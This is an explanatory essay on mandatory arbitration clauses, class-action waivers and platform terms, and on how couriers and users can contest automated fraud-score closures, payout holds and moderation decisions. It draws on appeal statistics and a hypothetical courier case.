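# Mandatory arbitration clauses and the contestability of AI-driven platform decisions

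## Automated platform decisions, arbitration and what it means to contest a decision

A mandatory arbitration clause is a contract term that sends future disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Many online platforms, including delivery and ride-hailing apps, put such a clause in the terms that people must accept to open an account. They often add a class-action waiver, which bars users from bringing or joining a claim on behalf of a group. These platforms also use software to make many decisions about their users. When one of those decisions is wrong, the arbitration clause governs much of what the user can do about it outside the company. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) of 1925 makes most of these clauses enforceable.

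An automated decision is a decision about a user that software makes wholly or mainly, using methods that range from fixed rules to machine-learned scores. Platforms make such decisions about accounts, money and content. They may close or suspend an account, which is usually called deactivation when a worker earns through it. They may impose a payout hold, refusing to release funds they hold for a user, seller or worker. In moderation decisions, they may delete content or show it to fewer people. A single suspicion of fraud can lead to both a closure and a hold.

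In a hypothetical case, a delivery app closes a courier's account because of a fraud score, and the company withholds $640 the courier has already earned. From then on, the courier also loses about $700 a week in income.

### From signals to action

Fraud scores are based on records of behaviour. *Risk Entity Watch* (Settles, Zelvenskiy and Noru, 2023) describes how Uber builds them. The company's risk platform processes more than 50 kinds of event, including trip requests, logins and gift-card purchases. Each event involves several entities, such as a driver, a rider and a payment card. For every entity, the software computes measures such as the number of completed trips over six hours, seven days or 30 days. The combinations of event, entity, measure and time window produce thousands of signals. Payout requests go through the same risk checks.

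A model then combines the signals into a score. Some models learn from past cases with known outcomes and estimate a probability of fraud, and Uber uses such scores alongside business rules. Risk Entity Watch uses anomaly detection, which needs no labelled cases and ranks accounts by how much they differ from the rest. Unusual activity is weak evidence of cheating, since Settles and colleagues point out that a rider's yearly mileage can vary by three orders of magnitude without any fraud.

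The next step is a threshold, which Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write as a rule: act if *p*(*x*) > *τ*. In the courier's case, *x* is the data on file, *p*(*x*) is the model's estimate of the probability of fraud given that data, and *τ* is the cut-off. The file may contain a mistake and the estimate may be off, but the cut-off is a choice, since whoever sets it below certainty accepts some false accusations.

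Many systems use more than one cut-off. According to *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), financial institutions rarely use a single threshold to turn a fraud score into a decision; they weigh policies that approve, review or block. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) proposes two thresholds for both fraud detection and content moderation, so that software decides the confident cases and people review the uncertain ones. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one model predicts whether a post on Facebook or Instagram breaks a rule, and a separate system deletes it, demotes it or sends it to reviewers. Sorting cases this way saves labour, but when the model is confident and wrong, action against an innocent person takes effect before anyone has looked at the case.

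Companies differ on how much they leave to people. Uber's *Fraud activities*, a page for British users, promises that staff review every case, with a list of the signals that made the account stand out, and that "no account is ever deactivated automatically". Meta is giving software a larger role. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", with people still making the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. These are the companies' own descriptions, and workers in the United States have given a less reassuring one. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), based on interviews and a survey, found that workers generally had to appeal through the app or by email, to call-centre staff with little authority to overturn decisions. Proper human review requires a person with both the information and the authority to reverse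 the decision.

### Why an accurate system closes so many honest accounts

Suppose 1% of a platform's 1,000,000 couriers commit fraud, and its system closes the accounts of 90% of the fraudsters and 1% of the honest couriers. The system correctly closes 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudsters' accounts and wrongly closes 9,900 of the 990,000 honest couriers' accounts. More than half of the closures are wrong because there are 99 honest couriers for every fraudster.

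Let *f* be the share of couriers who commit fraud, *c* the share of fraudsters the system catches, and *e* the share of honest couriers it wrongly flags. The share of closures that are wrong is (1 − *f*)*e* / [(1 − *f*)*e* + *fc*]. With *f* at 1% and *c* at 90%, this share varies with *e* as follows.

| Honest couriers wrongly flagged | Right closures | Wrong closures | Share of closures that are wrong |
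|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 10% |
| 0.5% | 9,000 | 4,950 | 35% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 2% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 69% |

The share of mistaken closures also depends on how common fraud is. If 5% of couriers cheated and the error rate stayed at 1%, the system would close 45,000 accounts correctly and 9,500 by mistake, and the share of mistaken closures would fall to 17%.

All these figures are invented, and they assume that the system scores each courier once and that every flag leads to a closure. If reviewers cleared 80% of the flagged honest couriers and mistakenly cleared 5% of the flagged fraudsters, 1,980 wrong closures and 8,550 right ones would remain, reducing the share of closures that are wrong to 19%. Scoring couriers every week instead of once would give the system many more chances to err.

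Meta's figures show the same gap between two ways of counting mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put removals at under 1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced in the quarter. In a passage quoted by Social Media Today, Meta added that it had removed less than 0.1% of content incorrectly, and that "more than 90%" of removals on Facebook and "more than 87%" on Instagram were correct. The error rate looks negligible as a share of all content, but it could be nearly one in ten removals on Facebook and one in eight on Instagram. These accuracy figures come from Meta's own sampling, in which people label a selection of its decisions, and Meta acknowledges that the labellers sometimes err.

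The evidence for platform work is thinner. Of the 127 Texas workers Human Rights Watch surveyed, 40 had been deactivated at least once, and nearly half of those said the platform eventually cleared them. The sample was not representative, so it cannot give an error rate for the industry, but it does show that wrongful closures affect ordinary workers, some of whom have very little to fall back on. Of the 127, 44 could not have covered a $400 emergency, a smaller sum than the courier's $640.

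Measured error rates can also look too high. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) tested a detection method that flagged 466 accounts on one day. Only 81 were on the list of known fraudsters, a success rate of about 17%. The researchers checked 20 of the other accounts and found that the platform had since deactivated all of them, with case notes that pointed to payment fraud. They concluded that at least 87% of the flags had been right. Fraud often comes to light late, so their correction is reasonable. But it relies partly on the platform's own closures, and when a courier disputes a closure, the closure itself can't show that it was justified.

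### The five parts of contestability

Contestability is a person's practical ability to get a decision like this one looked at again and put right. It has five parts:

- **Notice.** The courier learns that the platform has made a decision, and that there is a way to challenge it.
- **Reasons.** The courier learns why, in enough detail to respond.
- **A chance to answer.** The courier can put forward facts and arguments.
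- **Review.** Someone with the power to reverse the decision looks again.
- **Remedy.** If the decision was wrong, the account reopens and the $640 arrives, perhaps with compensation for the lost weeks.

Legal scholars and designers have arrived in different ways at much the same list of what contesting a decision involves. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics framework. Submitters disagreed about the purpose of contestability but described a common sequence: notice of a decision, an explanation, a clear path to review, the review and a new outcome. Many also wanted redress, such as compensation. Some warned that human review has its own problems, including fatigue, bias and the volume of cases.

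In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual legal right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the fair-procedure rules that American law imposes on government. Stanford CISAC's *Challenging the Machine* notes that the Constitution's Due Process Clause already requires contestability across many government decisions. A private delivery app has no such constitutional duty, so the courier's rights depend on the contract and on whatever statutes apply. Kaminski and Urban also distinguish ways of writing the right, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises. A lawmaker can fix the deadlines and forms in advance, or declare that people may contest and leave the details to others. The law can also supply grounds on which a challenge should succeed, or only a procedure for making one.

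Reasons are of little use to someone who can't test them. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) gives the example of a person who is told that their risk score was 0.73 but cannot verify the score or produce evidence against it. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. In the resolved cases, people with at least partial access to the evidence won 101 of 109, and people without access won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that the cases which reach litigation are a selected group and that confidential arbitrations may be missing altogether, so the gap is weak evidence of what access would do for the courier. It is still a reason to ask what material a reviewer will have.

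Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which accepts the decision as correct and asks what the person should change to get a better one. Advice to deliver more regularly is recourse, and it doesn't help a courier who never cheated. To contest the decision, the courier needs grounds that should persuade the decision-maker by its own standards. The data may be wrong, as when a faulty GPS trace shows the courier far from the customer's door. Other evidence, such as a photograph of the handover, may outweigh the score. Or equally well-supported models may give different predictions for the same person, which leaves the platform little reason to trust the one it happened to choose. The courier may have the photograph on a phone, but only the platform can find out what its other models would have predicted.

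*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) proposes that a serious possibility of error should be enough to open a review, while overturning the decision should require stronger evidence. A platform that demands proof of innocence before reviewing a decision merges the two standards. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that an internal appeal unit should have an outside body above it, such as an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator, and that the provider should not control what that body may hear. An arbitrator resembles such a body, but the platform's own contract defines the arbitrator's powers.

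### Arbitration, class actions and the FAA

In arbitration, the two sides present their dispute to an arbitrator, or sometimes a panel of three. They choose the arbitrators themselves, or an arbitration organisation appoints them. The arbitrator considers documents, may hold a hearing by phone or video, and issues a decision called an award. A court can convert the award into a judgment, so a courier who wins can enforce the result.

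Arbitration differs from court in three ways that matter most to a user. Court files and hearings are normally open, while arbitration is private. A party who loses in court can appeal on the ground that the judge misread the law, but under the FAA a judge may set aside an award only for a few reasons, such as corruption, evident bias or an arbitrator exceeding the powers the parties gave, so ordinary mistakes usually stand. Court rulings can also bind later courts, whereas an award settles only the dispute between that user and the company. If an arbitrator finds the fraud score unreliable, the next courier who challenges it has to prove that again.

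A class action lets one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. It helps with small claims mostly by spreading the legal costs. If a lawyer charged $300 an hour and needed ten hours, recovering the courier's $640 would cost $3,000. If the platform had withheld $640 from each of the 9,900 couriers whose accounts were wrongly closed in the example above, the claims would total about $6.3 million, and even a lawsuit costing $1 million would cost roughly $101 per courier. Class actions can also challenge the system behind the decisions. Lyons and colleagues recount Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, which matched welfare payments against tax returns and demanded repayment of supposed debts. Individuals won reversals at a tribunal, but the scheme continued until a class action led the government to concede that it was unlawful. However, lawyers' fees reduce what class members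 receive, and a court may refuse to treat thousands of fraud findings as one case if each depends on its own facts.

The FAA gives a clause its force against these alternatives. Section 2, in the U.S. Code's *Validity, irrevocability, and enforcement of agreements to arbitrate* (2023), makes a written arbitration term in a contract involving commerce "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", except on grounds that would undo any contract, such as fraud, or under a separate chapter that Congress added in 2022 for sexual assault and harassment disputes. Under Section 4, in the U.S. Code (2003), a judge must order the parties to arbitrate if they agreed to do so and one of them has refused. Section 1 exempts the employment contracts of some transport workers, and courts have had to decide which couriers that covers.

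Defenders of arbitration emphasise its speed, low cost and informality. Speed matters a great deal to the courier, who loses more in a week than the $640 hold. The procedure is simpler than in court, people can take part without a lawyer, and companies often agree to pay most of the fees. Defenders add that few lawyers would take a $640 case to court, so the realistic alternative for most users is no hearing at all.

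Critics answer that small-claims courts also hear modest disputes cheaply, and do so in public. The company writes the arbitration clause, and it may appear before the same arbitrators many times while the courier appears once. Limits on document exchange can keep the courier from getting the fraud score and its inputs, which are the evidence the courier needs. Statistics on arbitration outcomes bear on how often these problems occur, but the objection to the class-action waiver doesn't depend on those statistics. Even a fair and quick arbitrator who hears one courier's case can order the company to pay the $640 and leave unchanged the threshold that produced the other 9,899 wrong closures.

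## Reading the terms: the clauses that limit recourse

Whether the courier can challenge the closure, and what a successful challenge could bring, depends first on the contract with the platform. The contract may consist of several documents, such as general terms of use, a courier agreement and a payments policy. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), for example, service-specific terms override the general ones where the two conflict. The version also matters, because the company may have changed the terms since the courier signed up.

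The clauses that govern the account and the money limit what the courier can win in court or in arbitration. They appear outside the section headed "Disputes," so that section is a poor place to start.

### The account and the money

A sole-discretion clause lets the company close an account for any reason it chooses. Amazon reserves the right to "refuse service, terminate accounts" and remove content "in its sole discretion". *Amazon Conditions of Use* (2026), from the platform-terms archive ConductAtlas, shows this wording in both the 2025 and current versions. Under such a clause, the courier could prove that every delivery was genuine and still lose the account dispute, because the company never agreed to close accounts only for fraud. A contract that lists the permitted grounds for closure is much better for the courier. If fraud is the only listed ground that fits, the company has to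 defend its fraud finding.

Many contracts also make users responsible for whatever happens under their login. Amazon's contract includes such a term, as does that of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. If a thief took over the courier's account and faked deliveries, a term like this would help the platform treat the thief's conduct as the courier's.

Payout terms may include a hold clause, which delays payment, or a forfeiture clause, which lets the company keep the money for good. Whether the courier can contest either one depends partly on the wording that triggers it. If the company may withhold earnings when it "suspects" fraud, a high fraud score is enough, but if fraud must have "occurred", the courier can argue that it didn't. A hold with no end date can work like a forfeiture, since the company never has to announce that it is keeping the $640.

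A liability cap limits how much the company must pay even if it was wrong. X, the social network, caps its liability at $100 per covered dispute, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. Anthropic's cap is the greater of $100 and the amount the user paid in the previous six months, according to the software-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Consumer Terms*. Amazon excludes liability for "damages of any kind" as far as the law permits.

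Six weeks after the closure, the courier has lost $4,200 in income and is still owed $640. A $100 cap on the whole claim would leave about 2% of that $4,840. A cap based on what the user has paid the platform would be no better, because a courier typically receives money from the platform and pays it little. A cap that mentions only "damages" may not apply to the $640, because pay for finished work is a debt.

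Some contracts also shorten the time for bringing a claim. X's 2026 terms allow one year for claims under federal law and two years for claims under state law. Its earlier terms allowed one year for all claims. State law often allows more time for claims under a written contract. A courier who spends months on appeals inside the app could use up much of a one-year limit, unless the contract or the law pauses it.

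### Where the dispute goes

Many contracts require a notice of dispute, a written complaint followed by a waiting period, before any formal claim. OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions* is a web form for this purpose, and either side may start arbitration if 60 days pass without a solution. The wait gives a company time to correct a plain mistake cheaply, and it does little harm to a user who has lost only a subscription. The courier, however, would lose $6,000 in income over 60 days without work, more than nine times the held pay.

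The arbitration clause may be narrow or broad. One that covers "disputes about payment under this agreement" would leave a discrimination claim for the courts, while one that covers "any dispute relating to your use of the app" would probably send that claim to arbitration. The clause may also name the organisation that runs the arbitration, set the place of any hearing, divide the fees and cover disputes that began before the courier accepted it.

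A delegation clause lets the arbitrator, instead of a judge, decide whether a dispute belongs in arbitration. It may be a single sentence, so it is easy to miss. OpenAI's *Applicant Arbitration Agreement*, a contract for people seeking jobs at the company, gives the arbitrator "exclusive authority" over disputes about the agreement's validity, scope and enforceability. It leaves some questions to courts, including whether its class-action waiver is enforceable. If the courier's contract had a clause of this kind, the courier would have to argue to an arbitrator that the arbitration terms are unfair.

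A class-action waiver usually accompanies an arbitration clause, but it can appear without one. X sends disputes to courts in Texas but bars users from bringing many claims as class actions. A courier who finds no arbitration clause still has to check for a waiver before counting on a group lawsuit.

Some contracts also restrict public injunctions, which are court orders that make a company stop an unlawful practice for the benefit of the public. Where the law forbids closing accounts based on a score alone, for example, a court could order a platform to stop doing so. A contract may try to rule out such orders altogether, or it may keep them out of arbitration and leave them to a court. If they are left to a court, the courier might need two proceedings, one for the $640 and one to change the practice.

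A batching rule groups the demands of couriers who file at about the same time with the same lawyers, and may make some couriers wait.

### Exceptions, opt-outs and changes

Most of these restrictions have exceptions, and small-claims court is the most common. These courts typically limit damages to a few thousand dollars, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's New User Agreement Seeks to Curb Class-Action Suits* (2026). The courier's $640 in pay is well under that limit, but lost income adds $700 a week to the claim. With a limit of $5,000, a claim for both would fit after six weeks but be too large after seven, unless the courier gave up part of it. Many small-claims courts can award money but can't order a platform to reopen an account. A liability cap in the contract would also apply in small-claims court.

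An opt-out window lets a user reject the arbitration clause and keep the account. Reddit gave its advertisers 30 days when it introduced arbitration in August 2025, according to *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) in the advertising trade publication PPC Land. OpenAI also lets users opt out. The option is valuable, but for most people it expires before a dispute arises. If the courier signed up in January with a 30-day window and the platform closed the account in June, the deadline had passed months earlier.

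The last clause to look for is the company's right to change the terms, because it can use that right to add any of the others later. Amazon's 2025 Conditions of Use let the company make changes "at any time". In the version of its Prime membership terms current in May 2026, Amazon reserved the right to make changes without notice and treated continued membership as acceptance. Under the 2024 customer agreement for Amazon Payments, the company's payment service, the "sole remedy" for customers who objected to a change was to contact the company and close their account. Leaving a shopping site may be an inconvenience, but the courier would lose $700 a week by leaving the platform.

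Changes to the terms can also apply to past events. X applies the forum rules in its 2026 terms to "pending and future disputes", regardless of when the underlying events took place. A courier with a dated copy of the old terms can at least show what they allowed at the time of the closure.

### Amazon's terms of 14 August 2026

Amazon's current Conditions of Use for US customers contain most of these clauses. Amazon dropped arbitration in 2021, after customers filed about 75,000 individual arbitration demands over its Alexa voice assistant. Its terms then required every dispute to go to state or federal courts in King County, Washington, where the company is based, until Amazon brought arbitration back in the August update.

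The new clause covers almost every claim relating to the use of an Amazon service, or to products that Amazon sells or distributes or that others sell through Amazon.com. It applies whenever the dispute arose, except that lawsuits already pending on 14 August continue in court, as Morton (2026), in *Amazon Reinstates Arbitration, Class Action Waiver After Costly Mass Claims*, reported. PPC Land lists three other exceptions:

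- Customers may use small-claims court if their claim qualifies where they live.
- Either side may go to court for an order that protects its intellectual property, or for one that prevents further lawbreaking and so benefits the public at large.
- A court, not an arbitrator, decides whether the parties followed the steps that must come before arbitration.

Suppose Amazon's software wrongly closes a shopper's account that holds a $640 gift-card balance. The shopper must first contact customer service. If that fails, the shopper sends a notice of dispute on Amazon's claim form and negotiates in good faith for 60 days. Arbitration can begin only after the 60 days end or, if either side asked for a settlement conference in time, after that conference ends, whichever is later.

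The case then goes to JAMS, a private arbitration organisation, and a single arbitrator hears it under its streamlined rules. The hearing takes place by video, in the shopper's home county, or at another place the parties agree on. Where Amazon's terms conflict with JAMS's minimum standards of fairness for consumers, the standards prevail. The arbitrator must issue a written award that decides each claim. Amazon promises to pay most of the cost.

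In some ways this is an improvement for the shopper. Under the earlier terms, a customer in Florida with a $640 claim had to pursue it in a court on the other side of the country. That customer can now use a local small-claims court or attend a hearing by video. The August change did not take away the right to a jury trial, because customers had already given that up under the earlier terms.

Under the terms, customers may seek relief only for themselves, and an award in one customer's case carries no weight in another's. When lawyers who work together file 25 or more similar demands within six months, JAMS groups them into batches. Both sides must then disclose any agreements with outside investors funding the claims.

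Accounts of the public-injunction rule differ. TechSpot's *Amazon makes it harder for customers to sue* (2026) reports that the terms bar requests for public injunctions. PPC Land reports that the terms only exclude these requests from arbitration and send them to the King County courts. PPC Land's account is probably the better reading because it is more detailed and fits the exception for suits that benefit the general public. On that reading, a customer could still ask for a public injunction, but only in Washington state.

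JAMS's appeal procedure applies to awards of $250,000 or more and to mass arbitrations, so neither side could use it in an individual dispute over $640. Washington law still governs most claims, but if a product bought through Amazon injures someone or damages their property, the law of the state where the harm occurred now applies.

After the August update, Amazon still claims sole discretion to close accounts and still excludes liability for damages. An arbitrator would therefore have to consider whether the closure broke any promise, and then whether the law allows Amazon to exclude liability for the loss. The shopper's best argument may be that the $640 balance is the shopper's own money, not damages.

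The same contract contains rules that detection software might apply wrongly. A customer may use an AI agent, software that acts on the customer's behalf, only if the agent identifies itself and does not hide by imitating the speed or pattern of human typing. If Amazon mistook a person's unusually regular typing for a disguised agent and closed the account, that dispute would also go to individual arbitration.

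Amazon announced the change by email on the day it took effect. The email, *Important Updates to Our Terms & Conditions* (2026), disclosed the arbitration agreement and the class-action waiver, and described arbitration as "a fast and efficient way to resolve concerns". It mentioned a mandatory procedure before arbitration, but not the 60-day wait or batching. Continued use of any Amazon service counted as agreement. Customers didn't have to tick a box and couldn't opt out, and Prime members who disagreed had to cancel.

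Bensinger (2026) pointed out in *Amazon reinstates binding arbitration, bars class-action lawsuits* that companies often give weeks of warning before such changes. Courts would have to decide whether a same-day email binds everyone who kept shopping.

### How other services compare

Companies differ on where they send disputes, and some have changed their approach in the past two years. The Amazon, Reddit and Google entries below are based on PPC Land, the X entry on CryptoSlate, the OpenAI entry on the company's dispute form, and the Anthropic entry on ConductAtlas' summary.

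| Contract | Date | Where disputes go | Other terms that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, US shoppers | 14 August 2026 | Individual arbitration or small-claims court | Class-action waiver, 60-day notice period, no opt-out |
| Amazon, sellers | 4 March 2026 | Arbitration | The update also set rules for AI agents |
| Reddit, advertisers | 7 August 2025 | Arbitration | Class-action waiver, 30-day opt-out |
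| Google, advertisers | July 2026 | No arbitration requirement in some markets | Google dropped the requirement weeks after a mass arbitration campaign began |
| X, users | 2026 | Courts in Texas | Class-action waiver, $100 cap, one- and two-year time limits |
| OpenAI, users | Undated | Arbitration | 60-day informal step, opt-out |
| Anthropic, consumers | Undated | Courts in San Francisco | Cap of $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater |

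None of these is a courier's contract, and a delivery app's terms for workers may differ from its terms for customers. Amazon's terms, for example, vary by user. In October 2025, shoppers could still sue Amazon in King County, but that month a federal judge in Washington, D.C., sent a lawsuit by a company and an individual against Amazon's retail and payment businesses to arbitration (Contreras, 2025, *N-Bar Trade, Inc., et al. v. Amazon.com Services LLC, et al.*).

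A contract that lets users go to court can still limit their recourse. An X user with a $640 loss can go before a judge, but only in Texas and with a $100 liability cap to overcome. An OpenAI user who opted out of arbitration in time may be in a stronger position, even though OpenAI's standard terms require arbitration.

### How common the clauses are

By June 2026, ConductAtlas had applied its *Mandatory Arbitration and Class Action Waiver* label to 133 of the 343 platforms it tracked, or 39%. The site captures the terms automatically and uses software to sort the clauses into types.

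The method produces errors. ConductAtlas' page on Amazon's August 2026 terms includes a summary, written by a model and not checked by a person, that still lists the King County courts as the venue for disputes. A change notice on the same page correctly records the switch to arbitration. Such errors could push the count up or down. The label also combines two clauses that can occur separately, as they do at X, so it is unclear how the figure counts platforms that use only one of them.

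Even an accurate figure would describe only the platforms on the site's list, which isn't a random sample of the services people use. It also wouldn't show how many people the clauses cover, because a small app counts the same as Amazon. Amazon's switch in August changed the terms for all of its US customers but could add at most one platform to the total.

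## Using the platform's own appeal

Most platforms that close accounts let people appeal to the platform itself, and the courier would normally start there. An internal appeal is free, and a successful one can reopen the account and release the $640 without anyone having to interpret the arbitration clause. If it fails, the courier will need the paperwork from it for any further challenge.

### Preparing and filing the appeal

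The courier first needs to find the notice of closure, which may be an email, a message in the app or just an error at login. A useful notice gives the reason, the rule the company applied and the appeal deadline. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, proposes a "Deactivation Card" that puts the policy clause, time-stamped evidence and an appeal button on one screen. Its mock-up gives the worker 48 hours to appeal and an estimated decision time of 24 to 72 hours. If the notice mentions only "fraudulent activity", the courier can write back at once to ask which deliveries and rule the company means.

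The app may soon lock the courier out completely, so the courier should save evidence before arguing the case. Useful records include the delivery history, earnings statements, messages with customers, photographs of handovers, the phone's own location history and the terms in force on the day of the closure. Every screenshot should show a full date. *FareShare* (2025) describes how organisers in Washington State rebuild 12 weeks of a driver's earnings from screenshots to calculate lost wages. One participant said that in old cases it can be hard to tell which year an August screenshot is from.

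Good records can decide an appeal. When the delivery company Favor accused a worker of failing to complete an order, she sent pictures and location data, and Favor reinstated her a week later, according to Human Rights Watch, though she still fell behind on her rent. The grocery service Shipt said that over 10% of another worker's deliveries had been late, but her screenshots showed one late delivery in more than 60. She took the company's online course because that seemed easier than appealing. Shipt then closed her account for not completing the course, and she had to take it twice more to get back on. Anyone who accepts a corrective step like this should keep proof of completing it.

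The platform holds records that the courier can't see, such as device logins, customer complaints and the score itself. Some privacy laws give people a right to request such data. California's gives a company 45 days to answer, far longer than many appeal windows, and allows an extension. The courier therefore has to send the data request with the appeal instead of waiting for the answer.

A platform may allow only one appeal. YouTube allows one per terminated channel and answers further attempts with the same template email, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported. The courier's first appeal should therefore be complete. It can go through the disputed deliveries one by one, explain anything that might look odd (a new phone, a faulty GPS trace), and ask for human review. It can also ask separately for the account and the $640, because the company could reopen the account and keep the money. The courier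 should then save every reply with its date, sender and any reference number. This includes chat transcripts, which may disappear when the chat window closes.

Deadlines for later steps may keep running during the appeal, and a message to customer support may not count as a formal notice of dispute. If the appeal takes 90 days and the courier sends that notice only afterwards, starting a 60-day wait, the courier would lose 150 days of work, or $15,000, before arbitration could begin. If the contract lets the two periods overlap, the loss is 90 days, or $9,000. Some contracts prevent this by making the internal appeal a precondition, and a claim filed too early could then stall or fail.

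### What happens to an appeal inside the company

The simplest design is automated re-scoring, in which software runs the case again. If neither the data nor the model has changed, the score will normally be the same and still above the cut-off. Suppose all 9,900 of the wrongly closed couriers in the earlier example appealed. Running the same model on the same files would reopen none of their accounts. A second check that was equally accurate but made its mistakes independently would clear 9,801 of them, along with 900 of the 9,000 fraudsters. An appeal is therefore most useful when it adds evidence or methods that the first decision lacked. YouTube has acknowledged using AI to help process creators' appeals, according to PiunikaWeb. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone.

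Many companies send appeals to outsourced reviewers, often in call centres. A reviewer who sees only a high score has no basis for disagreeing with it. Some reviewers never receive evidence that the worker wants to supply. *Fired by An App* (2023), which Rideshare Drivers United produced with the Asian Law Caucus, includes the case of a Lyft driver accused of staring at a passenger who, the driver said, had been asleep. Lyft declined the driver's offer of dashcam video. An Uber driver in Los Angeles County learned why he had lost his account only when he went to small-claims court.

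The European Commission provisionally found that appeals on Facebook and Instagram make it hard for users to explain why they disagree or submit supporting material, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Meta denies breaking the law and says it has changed its appeal tools.

Workload also limits what reviewers can do. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, counts 15.4 million complaints at TikTok in the EU in the second half of 2025. TikTok had 3,738 EU moderation staff in the following half-year, down from 6,354 in October 2024 (Social Media Today, 2026). If 3,738 moderators had examined every complaint, each would have handled more than 30 per working day on top of ordinary moderation.

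A specialist team can do much better. Lyft's safety team contacts the person who complained and any witnesses, and checks messages and route data before it decides, according to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*. Uber told Minnesota officials in *Driver access to the platform* (2023) that it bans no rider or driver over a safety report "without a human review". That promise doesn't cover the courier's case, which is about fraud. If even a careful team refuses an appeal without giving a reason, the worker can't tell what evidence was missing. Customers face the same problem. In 2024, US regulators accused Grubhub of locking diners out of accounts that held gift-card money.

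The speed of an appeal process is a poor guide to its quality. Uber says it resolves 99% of appeals within three days, but a quick template refusal would also count as a resolution. WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* reported that one Uber Eats courier waited several months before the company reinstated him. In Chicago, several Uber drivers got their accounts back after they asked a television station for help, according to ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026). The station may have chosen the strongest cases, but someone at Uber evidently had the authority to reverse those closures, and the drivers hadn't reached that person on their own.

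### What workers and users report

Rideshare Drivers United and the Asian Law Caucus surveyed 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers in California from April to July 2022. Two-thirds had lost access to an app, temporarily or permanently, and 30% of those received no explanation. Among deactivated drivers, 40% of those on Uber and 16% of those on Lyft said the company hadn't told them enough about how to appeal. On each platform, 10% appealed successfully.

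That 10% is a share of all deactivated drivers, including people who never appealed. On Uber, another 9% appealed and heard nothing, and 9% got a reply but felt the company hadn't seriously considered their case. If these groups made up everyone who appealed, about 36% of appeals succeeded (10 of every 28). Rideshare Drivers United distributed the survey through its members, their networks and Facebook advertisements, so drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The group is also in a dispute with Uber over appeals. In April 2026 it sued the company for allegedly ignoring the appeals process required by Proposition 22, California's 2020 law on app-based drivers (Wallace, 2026, in *USA*).

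The Texas survey by Human Rights Watch found similar results on notice. Of the 40 deactivated workers surveyed, a third (about 13) had received no explanation, and over a third couldn't work out how to appeal. The group is small and neither survey used a random sample, but surveys in two different states both found that close to a third of deactivated workers were given no reason they could respond to.

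Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* includes two very different accounts of how often New York drivers succeed in appealing deactivation. The Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund surveyed 341 deactivated drivers, and 95% of the 154 Uber drivers who had tried to appeal reported no success. The Independent Drivers Guild, which helps drivers appeal, said it had won reinstatement for more than 4,000 drivers in a single year, or 90% of the cases it opened, and suggested that fraudulent responses had fooled the survey's organisers. Both figures could be accurate, but neither is a success rate for New York drivers in general, because the guild counted only cases it opened and the survey may have attracted drivers who were still locked out.

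An online experiment by Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) suggests that a chance to write to the company does little by itself to make a decision feel fair. Participants imagined that a social media platform had made an automated moderation decision against them. Compared with having no appeal, none of the appeal designs tested improved participants' ratings of the system's fairness, accountability and trustworthiness, or of how much control they felt. Many participants used their written appeals to ask for a human reviewer. *AppealMod* (2023) points out that the cases were hypothetical and that nothing the participants wrote could change the outcome. The experiment therefore leaves open how people would rate an appeal they could win.

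### What a reversal rate can show

The DSA requires large platforms to publish the outcomes of internal complaints. In the second half of 2025, by Maynard's count, the platforms reversed 17.7 million of the 45.3 million decisions for which they disclosed an outcome, or 39.1%. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a lower figure, 30% of 165 million, for the whole period since the rules took effect. Rates vary widely between services.

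| Service, second half of 2025 | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |

Maynard treats the reversal rate as close to a platform's own estimate of its error rate, but most people never appeal. In the last quarter of 2019, YouTube removed 5.9 million videos. Users appealed 109,000 removals and won 24,000, or 22% of those appeals, according to Tubefilter (2020). Those 24,000 videos were 0.4% of all removals. The true error rate could have been anywhere above that, since nobody had rechecked the other 5.8 million.

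Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *w* the share of wrongly treated people who appeal, and *r* the share of rightly treated people who appeal. If reviewers decided every appeal correctly, the reversal rate would be *ew* / [*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*]. With *e* at 9%, *w* at 30% and *r* at 3%, the company would reverse about half of the appeals. If only 10% of the wrongly treated people appealed, it would reverse about a quarter, although the accuracy of its first decisions would be the same.

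Published figures show how far apart the two measures can be. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says around 91% of Facebook enforcement was correct, about the same as in 2025. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes from users in the EU, overturned 187 of the 341 Facebook removals it was able to examine, or 55%, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Both numbers could be right, because people who take a dispute to an outside body are a small and unusual group.

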